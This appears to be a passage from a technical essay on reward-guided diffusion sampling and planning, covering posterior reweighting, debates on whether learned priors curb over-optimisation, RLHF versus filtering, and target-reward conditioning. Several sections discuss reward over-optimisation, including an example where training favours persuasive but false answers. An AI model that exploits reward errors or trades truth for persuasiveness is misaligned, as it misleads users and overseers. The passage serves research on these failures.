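In an environment that involves chance, even an exact sampler can choose bad plans. Suppose a robot can take a safe action, which always earns 5, or a gamble, which earns 10 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The gamble earns only 1 on average. If the training data contain both actions equally often and λ = 1, the weights are

safe: 0.5 × e⁵ ≈ 74

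gamble, won: 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1,101

gamble, lost: 0.45

Therefore, 94% of the plans in the posterior take the gamble, and it succeeds in nearly all of them. Reweighting the outcome along with the action is a mistake, because the robot can choose only the action. A planner that scored each action by its average return would choose the safe one. The problem doesn't arise when each action has only one possible outcome.

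### Does a learned prior make optimisation safe?

Researchers have debated whether guided diffusion answers the wider worry that an AI strongly optimising an imperfect goal will produce extreme and harmful results. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) discusses the claim that human values are fragile, so a system that learns them slightly wrong could produce a terrible outcome. Grace compares human values to faces, which don't look human without a nose, yet machine learning systems produce convincing faces without making that kind of error.

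In a forum exchange about this comparison, a critic objected that generating typical faces is a different task from finding whatever scores highest. A planner needs a reward that stays accurate when a strong search looks for its maximum, and learning such a reward is much harder than learning what ordinary examples look like. A defender of the comparison replied that a guided diffusion model combines a model of realistic images with a classifier and samples images that satisfy both, rather than looking for the most face-like image possible. A planner could combine a model of realistic futures with a measure of their value in the same way.

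The critic agreed that staying near the prior prevents nightmarish images, but argued that guidance still applies optimisation pressure and avoids the extremes only by favouring what is typical. This does little harm for faces, which are common in image data. The critic predicted that a model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce distorted faces under guidance, if it produced them at all, and argued that most good futures might be just as unlike a model's training data. The defender answered that developers could retrain the model on its own results, so that it learned to plan new things, and improve the reward model at the same time. The defender also said that stronger guidance makes diffusion planners produce plans that have higher predicted value but are less realistic.

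The posterior formula supports part of each position. An output the model rarely produces needs a much higher reward to make up for its rarity. This protects against rare errors, but it holds back rare successes just as strongly. If a brilliant essay and a bad one are equally rare and receive the same score, they are equally likely in the posterior. An output the model can never produce has zero posterior probability at every λ.

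*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) analyses this limit for data that lie on a flat surface within a larger space. The reward's own gradient can push samples off the surface and destroy their structure. Taking the gradient through the average ending avoids this, because the average ending always lies on the surface and depends only on the part of the noisy state that runs along it. For a simple class of score models, Guo and colleagues prove that repeated guidance of this kind converges to the best trade-off between the reward and a penalty set by the pretraining data. They call this a fundamental limit on what guidance can achieve.

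They also study a version that retrains the diffusion model on its own guided outputs, much as the defender proposed. For a concave reward, this version converges to the highest reward on the surface, and the remaining gap after K rounds is roughly proportional to 1/K. At least in this setting, retraining can therefore overcome the pull toward typical outputs, but the outputs still can't leave the surface. Retraining also weakens the prior's protection against errors in the reward.

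### Is conditioning safer than reinforcement learning?

A faulty reward might do less harm when it is used to filter a fixed model's outputs than when it is used to train the model. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback is worse than filtering in this way. In the comments, davidad argues that it is, because human raters reward signs of quality, such as impressive reasoning, which usually accompany real quality in internet text. Filtering preserves that connection, whereas training can strengthen the signs without improving the quality.

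Sam Marks illustrates the argument with a model that mixes three abilities. One makes an answer both true and persuasive, another only true, and the third only persuasive. Suppose the three have equal weights, and their contributions before weighting average 1, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary answer then has an average persuasiveness of 1 and an average truth score of 0.67. If we keep only answers with a persuasiveness of 2, their average truth score is 1.17. Training that adjusts the weights to maximise persuasiveness alone would use only the third ability, and would also reach a persuasiveness of 2, but with a truth score of zero. Filtering rejects most answers, however, since only about 1 in 60 is that persuasive.

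Buck replies that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the posterior, which doesn't generally have worse problems of this kind than best-of-n. Paul Christiano points out that the trained model in Marks's example can't represent the distribution that filtering produces. He argues that, with a KL penalty, this mismatch can arise only if the model is limited in this way. Marks also doubts that the example explains the failures seen in practice, because they also occur with best-of-n.

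The posterior weights each output's pretrained probability by exp(λ r), so two outputs with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the pretrained model. The same is true of filtering by reward and best-of-n. At any given reward, all three methods therefore produce true and false answers in their original proportions, and they differ only in how often they produce each level of reward. If the highest-scoring answers are mostly false, all three fail under strong selection. Erik Jenner raises this possibility for filtering, for instance because human raters may prefer simple answers that are easy to follow but wrong.

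The levels they favour can still make a large difference. LawrenceC imagines a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one faulty sentence with a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences with a reward above 99 leaves about 10,000, so the faulty one appears about once in 10,000 draws. In the posterior with λ = 0.00014, the faulty sentence has more than half the probability, even though a sentence with a reward of 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one with a reward of 0. This is an extreme case of the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, and capping the reward would largely remove the effect.

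Exact guidance has the same advantages as conditioning, but approximate guidance can change which outputs appear at a given reward. For example, Dhariwal and Nichol's images at γ = 1 didn't show the intended classes, whereas photographs with the same classifier score usually would have.

### Aiming for a target reward

Instead of asking for as much reward as possible, a developer can ask for a particular amount. Hu and colleagues define a target distribution proportional to

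p(x) × exp(−(f(x) − y*)² / (2τ²))

where f(x) is the measured quality of an output, y* is the desired level and τ sets how closely outputs should match it. An output that scores far above y* is as unlikely as one that scores far below it. In LawrenceC's example, a target of 99.5 with a small τ would practically eliminate the faulty sentence. Errors that raise a bad output's score to the target level would remain.

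The sampler can still overshoot. If f(x) = x, y* = 3 and τ² = 1/2, this target distribution is the posterior from the Gaussian example at λ = 1, with a mean of 2.00. Approximate guidance with a deterministic sampler gives a mean of 3.23, above both the correct mean and the requested level. Hu and colleagues bound the distance between their sampler's distribution and the target by the sum of five errors. Collecting more measurements of f shrinks the error from estimating f, but doesn't remove the errors from the starting noise, the learned score, the step size and the use of the average ending.

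Planners can be conditioned on a target return in the same way. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which learns to generate trajectories for a given return. Because its training data contain many poor trajectories, it adds classifier-free guidance to favour better ones, so the effect of the guidance scale is again hard to predict. In the gambling example, conditioning on a return of 10 makes every plan a winning gamble, while conditioning on 5 selects the safe action. A modest target that is achievable according to the data is therefore safer than an ambitious one.

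### When over-optimising is acceptable

Sometimes a user needs only one good output, such as a restored photograph or a molecule that works. If 10% of guided designs work and failures are independent, testing 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one that works. The same success rate would be too low to control a robot that has to act on every output.

Hu and colleagues' method, BREAD, is designed for this kind of search. It generates one design at a time, measures its reward and updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the reward and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. One version guides the sampler toward a target reward, which it raises to the best value found so far. A second version guides the sampler toward designs whose predicted reward is high or uncertain, and often worked better. In one example with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an unguided painting had an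 ImageReward score of 0.31. The second version reached 1.75 after 11 rounds, compared with 1.61 for guidance that used the exact gradient of ImageReward.

BREAD also did better than a method that generated ten unguided candidates in each round and measured the most promising one. Selecting from unguided candidates works only if they include a good one, which may be why selection did worse here even though Lu and colleagues found that it can beat guidance. Hu and colleagues report that guidance helped most when the pretrained model rarely generated good designs.

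The results for BREAD show the best reward found so far, which is the right measure for a search but doesn't show how many designs failed. In the drug design test, the reward was the Vina score, a computer estimate of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. A laboratory test would still have to confirm the binding, and testing more candidates won't help if they all score well because of the same error in the estimate.
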